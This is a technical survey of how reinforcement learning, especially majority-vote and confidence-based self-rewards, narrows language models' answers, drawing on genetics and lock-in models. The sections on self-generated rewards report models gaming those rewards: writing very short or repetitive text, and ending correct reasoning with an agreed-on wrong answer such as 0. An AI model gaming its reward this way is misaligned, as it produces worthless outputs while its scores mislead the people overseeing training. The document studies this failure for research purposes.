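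Reinforcement bias in this sense raises the probability of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. This does not change the ratios between them, so it does not reduce diversity among correct answers. It is easy to confuse with the effect in Rad's equation, where the gain in an answer's *logit* is proportional to its probability, so the ratio of a more probable answer to a less probable one grows.

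Gai and colleagues also prove that selection bias does remove correct answers. They assume that a checker marks only a finite sample of the starting model's responses, and that correct responses outside the sample get no reward. A response with probability 0.20 has an 83 percent chance of appearing among eight samples, while one with probability 0.01 has an 8 percent chance. The common response is therefore more likely to be rewarded, and a rare one left out of the sample loses probability along with the errors. The survival of a correct response thus depends on sampling luck, much as the survival of a new mutation does.

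Both results describe only the optimum. If the penalty is weak, a training run of limited length can end far from it, with the common answers still above their original share. The later section on KL penalties discusses what these targets mean in practice.

### Measured losses under correctness rewards

Real models lose diversity after training, but reinforcement learning is only partly responsible. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. A third version, RL-Zero, had only the reinforcement learning. For each of 15 tasks,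 they drew 16 responses per prompt and measured differences in meaning by the distance between sentence embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
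| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, especially in the Think version, whose examples came from only two teacher models. Reinforcement learning restored a little diversity in the Think version. Some effects were much larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's.

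The 93 percent for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The RL-Zero variants answered between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. Training had not changed these models much, so a process that narrows the correct answers while eliminating errors had little chance to work.

Part of a fall in overall diversity is the disappearance of wrong answers, which is the purpose of training. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by repeating the measurement on correct responses only. The share of the loss that remained was 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions, and less than 10 percent on the programming test HumanEval. They measured distances between the final texts of the responses, without the reasoning, so the results can miss a loss of solution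 methods when the answers read alike.

Dang and colleagues found a similar order of events in much smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K reduced the variety of final answers, arithmetic steps and wording, and the model moved toward a single line of reasoning for each question. Further reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but could lower pass@k for larger k. Averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of an early checkpoint restored almost all of the pass@k lost in fine-tuning.

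Pass@k gives a more direct comparison for GRPO itself. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. Pass@1 rose on all three of their benchmarks, but pass@256 ended below the starting model's on two of them, MATH and the AMC23 competition set, so with 256 attempts the starting model solved problems that the trained one missed. Loss of alternative correct answers cannot explain this on its own, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k responses is correct. The trained model must have lost nearly all its correct responses to some questions, which requires either that a wrong answer became more likely or that training on other questions interfered.

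Huang and colleagues report a more drastic failure late in training. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly, which they attribute to a loss of solution strategies. They prove that, under certain conditions on step size and response length, a single strategy takes nearly all the probability on each question. They also prove that a given accuracy across many questions requires a minimum number of usable strategies, and they argue that training eventually leaves fewer than that. The simpler models above don't predict this drop. In Lochab's toy runs, for instance, the total probability of a correct output stayed high while the alternatives disappeared. If Huang and colleagues are right about the cause, the drop comes from using the same strategies for many questions,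 which a model of one question with separate logits leaves out.

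## How an agreement reward favours the commonest answer

Under a correctness reward, a common answer grows relative to a rare one only if both are correct, and this effect fades as the model stops making errors. Neither limit applies under an agreement reward, so the answer that is most common at the start of training increases its lead on average, whether or not it is correct.

### Homozygosity as the training objective

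If a model answers the same question twice, independently, the chance that both answers are a is p(a)², so the chance that they agree is Σ p(a)². Geneticists call this sum homozygosity, and it equals 1 minus the heterozygosity. For the Australian question, homozygosity starts at 0.315.

Under an agreement reward, each sample's reward is the fraction of the model's other samples that match it. A sample with answer a receives an average reward of p(a), so the average reward over all samples is Σ p(a) × p(a), which is the homozygosity. The plain policy gradient for this reward is Σ p(a) × ∇p(a), half the gradient of Σ p(a)². Each step therefore moves the model, on average, in the direction that raises homozygosity fastest. This makes the loss of diversity the training objective, whereas it was a side effect under a correctness reward.

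The previous section gave the expected change in an answer's logit as η times its probability times its reward above the average. For the Australian question, that is +0.034η for Sydney, +0.012η for Canberra, −0.025η for Melbourne and −0.022η for Perth. Sydney's first gains come almost entirely from Melbourne and Perth. Canberra's probability hardly changes at first, then starts to fall once Sydney's has grown. Canberra is the correct answer, but the calculation doesn't take correctness into account, so if the two cities swapped probabilities, the reward would favour Canberra just as strongly.

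Geneticists call this positive frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness rises with its frequency. The warning colours of some butterflies are an example. Predators learn to avoid the pattern they meet most often, so butterflies with a common pattern survive better than those with a rare one, whichever pattern is common.

### The mean flow for two answers

The majority-vote reward is easiest to analyse with two answers and groups of three. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out this case. Answer A has probability p and answer B has 1 − p. A sampled A earns the reward unless both other samples are B, so its expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A sampled B earns 1 − p² on average. The difference is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. The softmax gradient contributes a factor of p(1 − p), and the result is

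F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

F, the mean flow, is the average change in A's logit per step, divided by η. B's logit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. F is calculated here for REINFORCE without a baseline. In groups of three, subtracting the group mean multiplies F by 2/3, and GRPO multiplies the original F by √2, so these choices affect only the speed. A reward for pairwise agreement gives the same F, because the two answers' expected rewards again differ by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

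F is zero at p = 0, falls to −0.096 at p = 0.21, rises through zero at p = 0.5 to +0.096 at p = 0.79, and returns to zero at p = 1. An answer that starts below one half therefore becomes less likely on average, and one that starts above it becomes more likely. The same cubic gives the change in a gene variant's frequency when individuals with two different variants are less fit than those with two identical ones. Here it gives the change in a logit, so the change in p has a further factor of 2p(1 − p).

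At an even split the mean flow is zero, but the balance is unstable. Sampling noise soon moves p away from one half, and F then moves it further in the same direction. When p is close to one half, the log-odds grow by a fraction η/4 per step, so with η = 0.1 a small imbalance doubles about every 28 steps. Which answer gets ahead from a near tie depends on chance, as the next section describes.

Suppose instead that the correct answer starts at 0.4 and a single wrong answer at 0.6. The correct answer wins a vote of three with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, and in the other 65 percent of groups the wrong answer becomes the label. F is −0.048, so with η = 0.1 the correct answer's probability falls on average from 0.400 to 0.398 in the first step. If the updates follow the mean flow, it reaches 5 percent after about 180 steps. With nine samples per vote the correct answer wins only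 27 percent of the time, and with 65 samples about 5 percent, because larger groups more reliably pick the most common answer, which here is wrong.

### Convergence to the initial majority

He and colleagues state the long-run result as a theorem. They consider an idealised update that maximises the expected majority-vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and two answers start at 60 and 40 percent, the majority answer rises to 80, 92 and 97 percent over the first three updates, and the other answer falls below 0.1 percent after seven. The KL term measures the distance from the model at the previous step, so it does not hold the model near its starting point.

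By the theorem, the majority answer's probability converges to 1 geometrically, with the remainder shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. In the limit, the chains of reasoning that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions. Ordinary gradient steps would not preserve those proportions, for the reasons in the previous section.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that its probability rises at every step. The first assumption nearly always holds with a very large group, since the vote then picks the most probable answer, but it often fails with eight samples and a small lead. The second is too weak as stated, since a rising probability can level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the idealised solution. The rate of e^(−1/β) requires every step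 to cover the whole distance, and this rate has no clear meaning for the main experiments, which had no KL penalty.

Small gradient steps do not satisfy the stronger assumption when each answer has its own logit. Call the losing answer's probability q. When q is small, F is close to q in size, so q falls by about 2ηq² per step. The fraction of q lost in each step shrinks along with q, and the solution is

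q ≈ 1/(2ηt),

where t is the number of steps. In the example with η = 0.1, the correct answer takes about 180 steps to fall from 40 to 5 percent, another 430 to reach 1 percent, and another 4,500 to reach 0.1 percent.

A real model converged faster than the 1/t law predicts. He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout, and its share of the samples rose from between 7 and 15 percent to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 steps. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined share of all other answers fell by a factor of 11 to 44, whereas extrapolating the 1/t law from steps 20 to 25 gives a factor of 7 to 9. The difference could be due to the adaptive optimisers usually used to train language models, which enlarge small gradients.

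Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, prove convergence without assuming a stable majority. They average over all possible votes instead of sampling one, and break ties at random. For any vote that a less common answer wins, swapping that answer's count with the count of the leader, the most probable answer, gives a vote that the leader wins. The swapped vote is more probable because the leader is the more probable answer. The leader therefore always has a higher expected reward than the other answer, its odds grow at every update, and all the probability ends up on the answer that was most common at the start. The proof does not extend to training on sampled votes, where an unlucky run can change the leader.

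*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward with a KL penalty toward the initial model. The probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Strictly, a penalty toward a fixed model keeps the probability of the other answers slightly above zero. If the most likely answer starts at 60% and the penalty coefficient is 0.04, the other answers end with a combined probability of about 1 in 100 billion.

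### Other self-generated rewards

A model's confidence in each token it generates can also serve as its reward, without a vote. He et al. compared majority voting with four such rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. In the table, T is the number of tokens in a response, y(t) is the token at position t, π(t) is the model's next-token distribution at that position, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

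| Reward | Formula | How training fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the group's most frequent, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U, π(t)) | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ entropy of π(t) | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log π(t)(y(t)) | Repetition |
| Probability | product of π(t)(y(t)) over all tokens | Very short responses |

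The probability reward is the product of the token probabilities, so it shrinks as a response gets longer. If each token has probability 0.9, a response of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003, so the model learns to write very little. He et al. suggest averaging the log-probability over the tokens instead. This average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which the model can raise by repeating text. A response of 100 tokens at 0.9 has an average log-probability of −0.105. If the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text, each with probability 0.99, the average rises to −0.029, although the response is worse.

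Chen and colleagues observed both failures in a different setup. They rewarded each response with the log-probability that the original model gave it. When they used the total log-probability, responses became very short almost at once. When they used the average per token, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the model exploited repetitive tokens. Each failure appeared under two training algorithms. Both failures come from how the formulas count tokens. They do not require a self-reinforcing reward, since the original model did not change during training.

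Majority voting avoids this problem because it depends only on the final answer. Self-certainty was about as stable. He and colleagues attribute this to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which pushes the model less aggressively than maximising probability directly. Self-certainty is also less closely tied to common answers, since a very improbable response can still earn a high reward if the model's distributions along the way are far from uniform. The proof that the most common answer wins therefore does not carry over directly to self-certainty, although it also favours more concentrated distributions.

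### When sharpening helps

Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this concentration of probability on what a model already favours. If the model converges on the answer that was most common at the start for each question, its final accuracy is the share of questions for which that answer was right. Sharpening therefore raises accuracy when that share exceeds the model's initial accuracy.

Suppose the correct answer is the most common one on 70 percent of questions, with probability 0.6, and has probability 0.4 on the rest, where a wrong answer is more common. Accuracy starts at 0.54 and rises to 0.70 after full sharpening, when the model always gives its most common answer. If the correct answer is the most common one on only 30 percent of questions, accuracy falls from 0.46 to 0.30. Even in the first case, pass@8 drops from 0.99 to 0.70, because the model stops producing the correct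 answer on questions where a wrong one was more common. An evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss this loss.

He and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH-500. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts per step. The reward was trajectory-level entropy, not majority vote. Before and during training, they recorded the model's greedy answer, which comes from always taking the most probable next token. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether that answer was right. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

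In both problems that improved, the highest-reward sample was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. A changed greedy answer is therefore consistent with sharpening, because choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the response, or the final answer, that the reward favours overall. These runs support the general idea of amplification but do not test the theorem about majority votes. The four runs with 1,024 rollouts come closer to testing it, though the majority is very unlikely to change with a group that large.

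The calculation treats each question separately, so it cannot explain two cases in which real training did better than it predicts. Zuo and colleagues' trained model exceeded its initial majority-vote accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found a similar effect on problems outside the training set, where wrong majority answers became right about three times as often as they would have from fresh sampling alone.

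### Early gains

Early in training, majority voting often does about as well as an answer key. In He and colleagues' main comparison, on DAPO, it initially matched or exceeded training with labels on three competition benchmarks. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three datasets with groups of 32. The model's peak score on held-out competition problems was about twice its score before training. On two of the datasets, this peak matched the one reached with labels. On DAPO, the hardest dataset, the peak was about 75 percent of the final score with labels.

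Zhang and colleagues found equally small gaps on MATH-500. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.0 percent after majority-vote training and 51.8 percent after GRPO with labels, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.2 percent after either. However, these models had little to gain, since the Qwen model already scored 76.4 percent before training.

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training combines many questions into one update. They computed the update for Qwen3-4B-Base from the same responses twice, once with the correct labels and once with majority votes. They also split the questions into halves and compared updates across them to see how much difference to expect from the choice of questions alone. Updates from different halves had a cosine similarity of 0.606 (where 1 means the same direction) when both used correct labels, and 0.600 when one used majority votes instead.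 After a correction for sampling noise, majority-vote and correct-label updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models tested.

The wrong labels did little damage because their errors pointed in different directions and largely cancelled. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch, yet the combined update raised the expected correctness of 82 percent of them. At typical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. The mean flow F therefore describes how a question changes when trained alone, but only a small part of how it changes in a large batch.

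Whether errors cancel depends more on their pattern than on their number. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30 percent of the correct rewards at random, the direction of the update stayed the same. When they flipped the same fraction by a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, the update lost that direction. Even without such a rule, the two rewards matched only for single updates. By the end of training, the model trained on correct labels had higher held-out majority accuracy.

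### Later collapse

With more training, the gains disappear. In He and colleagues' runs, the majority-vote reward kept rising while both benchmark accuracy and the accuracy of the rewards fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts across all five rewards, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

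The accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model peaked after 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, then fell sharply just as the model's agreement with itself and its KL divergence from the starting model jumped. Training on the easier MATH problems also collapsed after more than two passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports a sharp decline when three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on MATH with a majority-vote reward.

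By this stage the final answer can be almost unrelated to the question. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost any problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case in which the reasoning was still correct. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a rotating wheel. Both responses earned the full reward because every other response to the same question also ended in 0.

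How soon a model collapses depends on the model and the questions. He and colleagues defined the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are accurate, and measured it for seven models. In a fast version of the test, the collapse step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more from training with labels. He and colleagues take this as a sign that those models' confidence was a better guide to correctness from the start. Seven models is a small sample, though, and the test does not measure initial majority accuracy directly.

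Shafayat and colleagues instead changed the questions, keeping only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these questions either by the starting model's accuracy or by how strongly its samples agreed; the second method requires no labels. Training did not collapse within three passes through this subset, and performance came close to what training with labels on the full dataset achieved. This fits the condition for useful sharpening, since the majority answer is more likely to be right on easy questions.

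Wrong initial majorities alone cannot explain the collapse, although He and colleagues present it as a consequence of their theorem. If every question converged to its initial majority answer, accuracy on the training questions would settle at the initial majority-vote accuracy instead of falling toward zero. A question about sucrose would end with the answer 0 only if that had been the most common answer at the start. The majority answers in the collapsed runs must therefore have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's first assumption.

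Another of Shafayat and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They used the starting model's majority votes as permanent labels for training. The wrong labels stayed wrong, but training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to training with updated votes. The collapse therefore depends on feedback from the changing model to its own labels. For one answer to take over many unrelated questions, the questions must also influence one another, which the mean flow for a single question leaves out.

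## Which of two close answers wins

The mean flow increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead, but it is very weak near a tie. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, A with probability 52 percent and B with 48 percent, so that A leads by 0.08 in log-odds. With groups of eight, a step size η of 0.1 and the group mean as the baseline, the mean flow adds about 0.003 to A's lead in the first step. A group that splits five to three for B reduces A's lead by 0.047. At first, random variation in the votes therefore affects the lead far more than the mean flow does. Once one answer is clearly ahead, the mean flow has the larger effect and the other answer rarely overtakes it.

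Each answer's chance of winning is its fixation probability, which Kimura calculated for genes. Hwang and colleagues derived it for majority-vote training, and their result needs only information available before training starts.

### The lock-in law

If each answer has its own logit and two answers lead the rest, then

P(runner-up wins) = Q(ζ / (σ√η)).

Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. It is 50 percent at x = 0, 16 percent at x = 1 and 2 percent at x = 2. The other quantities are:

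- ζ, the initial gap, which is the leader's log-odds over the runner-up;
- η, the step size;
- σ, the noise constant, which depends on the group size, the baseline and, more weakly, the probabilities of the other answers. For two answers, groups of eight and a group-mean baseline, it is 0.49.

The formula can be derived from the two-answer case. If the winning answer has a share f of the group, the update changes the log-odds by 2ηf(1 − f) in its favour. Near a tie, these changes have a variance of η²v per step, with v = 0.198 for groups of eight. On average, the update also multiplies the log-odds gap by 1 + ηr per step, with r = 0.41. This growth amplifies noise from earlier steps, so early votes affect the outcome more than later ones. Discounting each vote for the growth it missed gives the total noise a variance of ηv/(2r), or a standard deviation of σ√η, with σ² = v/(2r). The runner-up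 wins if the total noise in its favour exceeds the initial gap.

With η = 0.1, the first nine steps contribute half of the variance that determines which answer wins, and the first 29 contribute 90 percent. The winning answer takes roughly 180 steps to reach 95 percent probability, so the outcome is usually settled long before fixation.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the law with a ten-option question whose top two answers are close. With G = 8 and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins 30 percent of runs. By the formula, this corresponds to a lead of only about 0.035 in log-odds, or roughly 51 to 49. In 90 percent of 4,000 simulated runs, the leading answer stopped changing long before the median run reached fixation.

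The law is exact only in the limit of small steps, but the error is modest. For two answers with a predicted chance of 15.9 percent, the exact value is 15.7 percent at η = 0.1 and 14.3 percent at η = 1. Answers outside the leading pair have no chance of winning in the limit because, on average, the most probable answer gains on all the others.

Larger groups make the leader more likely to win. From a start of 52 to 48 with η = 0.1, the runner-up wins 35 percent of the time with groups of 4, 30 percent with groups of 8 and 22 percent with groups of 32. Quadrupling the group size from 8 to 32 rollouts reduces the noise only about as much as halving the step size would. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, raises the runner-up's chance of winning with groups of 8 from 30 to 35 percent.

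### Several close answers

When more than two answers are nearly tied, each one's initial logit receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ√η/√2, and the highest total wins. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed this rule in 1927 for how people choose between similar stimuli.

Self-reinforcing reward turns small differences at the start into large differences in outcome. In one check, three answers started at about 26, 25 and 24 percent, and five others shared the rest. The rule predicts that the three leaders win 63, 27 and 10 percent of the time. In 120,000 simulated runs with η = 0.03, their win rates were within about 0.1 percentage points of these predictions.

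### Comparison with Kimura's formula

The table compares the lock-in law for two answers and groups of eight with the neutral rule, under which an answer's chance of fixation equals its starting frequency.

| Runner-up's starting probability | Chance under neutral drift | Lock-in law, η = 0.1 | Lock-in law, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 40% | 21% |
| 48% | 48% | 30% | 5% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.002% |
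| 40% | 40% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Both rules are cases of Kimura's general formula, in which M(x) and V(x) are the mean and variance of the change per generation:

u(p) = ∫₀ᵖ g(x) dx / ∫₀¹ g(x) dx, with g(x) = exp(−∫ 2M(x)/V(x) dx).

With no selection, M is zero, so g is constant and u(p) = p. With a constant advantage, g is exponential, which gives the formula in the background section. For two nearly tied answers, the natural variable is the gap ζ, whose change has mean ηrζ and variance η²v. Then g(ζ) = exp(−rζ²/(ηv)), a bell curve with variance ηv/(2r), and the area under one side of it gives the lock-in law.

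A smaller learning rate η therefore acts like a larger population. Halving η quadruples the effective population size but halves selection per step, so selection becomes twice as strong relative to drift. Doubling the population at a fixed selection coefficient has the same effect in genetics.

Kimura also considered a gene whose advantage varies at random between generations. This is closer to majority voting, because near a tie A can win the vote in one group and B in the next. If the advantage averages zero, the fixation probability again equals the starting frequency. Under a majority-vote reward, the average is zero only at an exact tie, which is why the chances in the table fall so steeply.

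### Increasing returns and urns

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied a similar race in economics between two new technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people adopt them. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is better for them at that moment.

While neither technology is far ahead, buyers follow their own preferences, and A's lead in adoptions goes up or down by one at random. But if A gets far enough ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so everyone chooses A from then on and A wins. B can win in the same way. If A needs a lead of 10 and B needs a lead of 30, A wins with probability 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent, by the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers. When technologies become less useful as they spread, the barriers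 push the walk back instead of ending it, and the two technologies end up sharing the market.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes how chance can lock an economy into an inefficient technology that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. Arthur compared this mechanism to the founder effect in genetics, the lasting influence of the few individuals who happen to start a new population (quoted on the blog Snarkmarket).

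Arthur's random walk has no preferred direction until it reaches a barrier, which settles the outcome. Under a majority-vote reward, by contrast, even the smallest lead makes further gains slightly more likely. Economists usually reserve "lock-in" for cases where something better was shut out, as a critical discussion on FindLaw explains, but Hwang and colleagues apply the word to both right and wrong answers.

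Probability theorists use urns to study the same kind of early luck. In the simplest version, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each colour's share settles at a random value, mostly decided by the first few draws. If the chance of adding a colour rises faster than in proportion to its share, one colour eventually receives every new ball. Hwang and colleagues note that earlier work on such processes had found a normal-tail formula for races that start near a tie. They add the noise constant for majority votes and a proof that also covers answers besides the leaders.

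Early luck has a lasting effect in both urns and training, but for different reasons. In an urn, each new ball is a smaller share of the total, so later draws matter less. In training, every step has the same size, but early votes matter more because the mean flow amplifies them.

### Guarantees for a clear majority

Another analysis concerns how likely the initial majority is to survive a limited number of votes. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) developed *SIMIT*, a method for vision-language models to write their own practice examples. To explain why they avoid majority rewards, they studied a model that trains on one question and starts afresh for the next.

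They assume that each round of training moves the model exactly to the best policy under the reward and a KL penalty for departing from the initial model. If the vote always picks the most probable answer, the initial majority answer never becomes less probable relative to any other answer. Unlike the theorem of He and colleagues, this result does not depend on assuming that the majority stays the same.

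With a finite number of rollouts, the vote sometimes picks another answer. If the leader starts ahead of every other answer by at least δ in probability, the chance that the model's most probable answer changes at any point during T rounds is at most

T × (n − 1) × exp(−Gδ²/2),

where n is the number of possible answers. A second bound applies when the leader has more than half the probability. An answer that starts at 75 percent, for example, stays on top through ten rounds of 32 rollouts with a probability of at least 98 percent.

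The first bound is almost uninformative for close answers. On the Australian question, Sydney leads Canberra by 5 percentage points. With eight rollouts per round and ten rounds, the bound on the chance that the leader changes is about 30, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a 95 percent chance that Sydney stays ahead, each round would need about 5,100 rollouts. Under the lock-in law, Canberra's estimated chance of winning with groups of eight is a little under 20 percent at η = 0.1 and well under 1 percent at η = 0.01.

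The two analyses also describe different kinds of training. Kaya and colleagues' update starts from the initial model's probabilities in every round, so the effects of successive votes don't accumulate, whereas over many small gradient steps they do. Kaya and colleagues conclude that training is highly unlikely to correct a wrong majority at typical group sizes, which follows when the majority is large but not when the two answers are close in probability.

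### How shared parameters move the even point

Everything so far assumes that each answer has a separate logit. In a network with shared weights, an update that lowers Melbourne's logit may also change Sydney's and Canberra's.

The kernel is a table of these side effects, with one row and one column for each answer. Its entry for Sydney and Melbourne is how much Sydney's logit moves when training pushes on Melbourne's. Formally, K = JJᵀ, where J lists how sensitive each logit is to each weight. The step size η becomes the learning rate multiplied by κ = (K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂)/2, where 1 and 2 are the two leading answers. κ measures how much the gap between the two leaders moves when a push raises one and lowers the other.

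While two answers compete for the lead, the trailing answers usually lose most votes, and training pushes their logits down. If Sydney and Canberra lead, and Melbourne's logit is more closely tied to Sydney's than to Canberra's, pushing Melbourne down lowers Sydney more than Canberra. When training pushes both leaders up equally, the one with the larger diagonal entry in the kernel rises more. Hwang and colleagues use the term "spillover" for the combined effect on the gap between the leaders.

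Spillover can easily outweigh the luck of the votes. At a tie the reward favours neither leader on average, but spillover keeps pushing the gap in one direction. Its total effect on the gap does not shrink with the learning rate, whereas the noise shrinks with √η. The race is then even at some unequal split, and the formula becomes

P(runner-up wins) = Q((ζ + B) / (σ_K√η)).

B is the average spillover summed over the whole race, discounted in the same way as the noise. A negative B helps the runner-up. σ_K is the noise constant recalculated to include random spillover. Both are calculated from the kernel and the logits before training, which takes about a quarter of a second per run with groups of eight.

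In one of the paper's simulated cases, a third answer has 20 percent of the probability and lowers the leader's probability. The top two answers are then equally likely to win when the leader has about 41.7 percent and the runner-up 38.3 percent. At η = 0.01, the uncorrected law would put the runner-up's chance of winning from that position at about 3 percent. If the two start level, the corrected formula puts the chance of winning at 96 percent for the answer that the kernel favours.

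When each answer has a separate logit, a small learning rate makes the answer that starts ahead nearly certain to win. In a network, it also makes the outcome more predictable, but the likely winner can be the answer that starts second.

With some kernels, even an answer that starts in third place can be the most likely to win. Hwang and colleagues built a case in which four answers start at 30, 30, 25 and 15 percent, and each loss by the fourth answer raises the third. The third answer won 90 percent of 4,000 simulated runs. The corrected formula does not cover such cases, but a check on the kernel and the starting logits can identify them before training.

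### Tests on multiple-choice questions

To test these predictions, Hwang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. Each run trained a fresh copy of the model on one question until one letter reached 95 percent. Training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The later section on how answers spread covers separate runs on sets of questions.

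Before training, they measured the kernel for every question and simulated each run 2,000 times, with the kernel held at its initial value. They saved these predictions and the planned tests with digital fingerprints so they could later show that neither had changed. They did not fit any constant in the simulation to the outcomes.

The comparison model was a logistic regression on three features of the starting distribution: the gap between the two leading answers, the largest probability and the entropy. It had the advantage of being fitted to actual outcomes, using each half of the questions to predict the other half. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the leader won, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. The scores exclude runs with nearly certain predictions.

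| Runs | Number | Simulation | Fitted logistic model | Calibration slope of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, new learning rates and group sizes | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 | 0.84 |
| Llama-1B, new learning rate and group size | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 1.56 |
| Qwen-1.5B, AdamW optimiser with momentum | 600 | 0.159 | 0.216 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.5B, division by standard deviation | 602 | 0.129 | 0.204 | 0.95 |

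In every group, the simulation was clearly better than the logistic model, which had no access to the kernel. This shows that the kernel contains information about the winner that is not in the starting probabilities.

Without the kernel correction, the lock-in law failed on Qwen-1.5B in the new settings. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.241 to 0.295, mostly worse than always predicting 50 percent. It fit the outcomes only when its step size was multiplied by about 12 for groups of 4 and about 40 for groups of 32. The planned test of the rule for several close answers, also run without the correction, did not show that the rule beat a softmax rule.

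The step is inflated because the formula leaves out spillover, B. B differs from question to question, and without it those differences have to be counted as chance variation, which the formula can increase only through a larger η. If B has variance s² across questions and is unrelated to the initial gap, the step has to be multiplied by 1 + s²/(ησ²). This multiplier grows as the learning rate shrinks. Spillover was weakest in Qwen-7B, whose outcomes implied a multiplier of only 2.25.

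With the correction, the formula did almost as well as the simulation, with a Brier score about 0.002 higher on runs where the check found no strong third answer. Hwang and colleagues wrote the code for the corrected formula before comparing it with any results, but they calculated its predictions after training, so this is a slightly weaker test. The check flagged between 0.5 and 14 percent of runs, depending on the group. Among flagged runs with at least three close letters, a third letter won 31 to 61 percent of the time in groups with enough runs to tell.

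Qwen-1.5B started with a wrong answer in the lead and the correct answer second on 113 of its 500 questions. On these, the correct answer won 19 percent of runs with groups of 4, 15 percent with groups of 8 and 12 percent with groups of 32, close to the simulation's predictions of 19, 15 and 11 percent. Training on a single question can therefore sometimes overturn a wrong majority. These rates depend on the questions, which were chosen to cover a range of gaps.

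### Limits of the predictions

The simulation ranks questions by risk better than it predicts exact probabilities. The calibration slopes in the table run from 0.71 to 1.56, where a slope below 1 means the predictions were too extreme and a slope above 1 means they were too cautious. None of the three planned calibration tests established that the slope was between 0.8 and 1.25. The simulation also leaves out the effect of momentum in the optimiser, which reduced the leader's share of wins by 2.3 percentage points.

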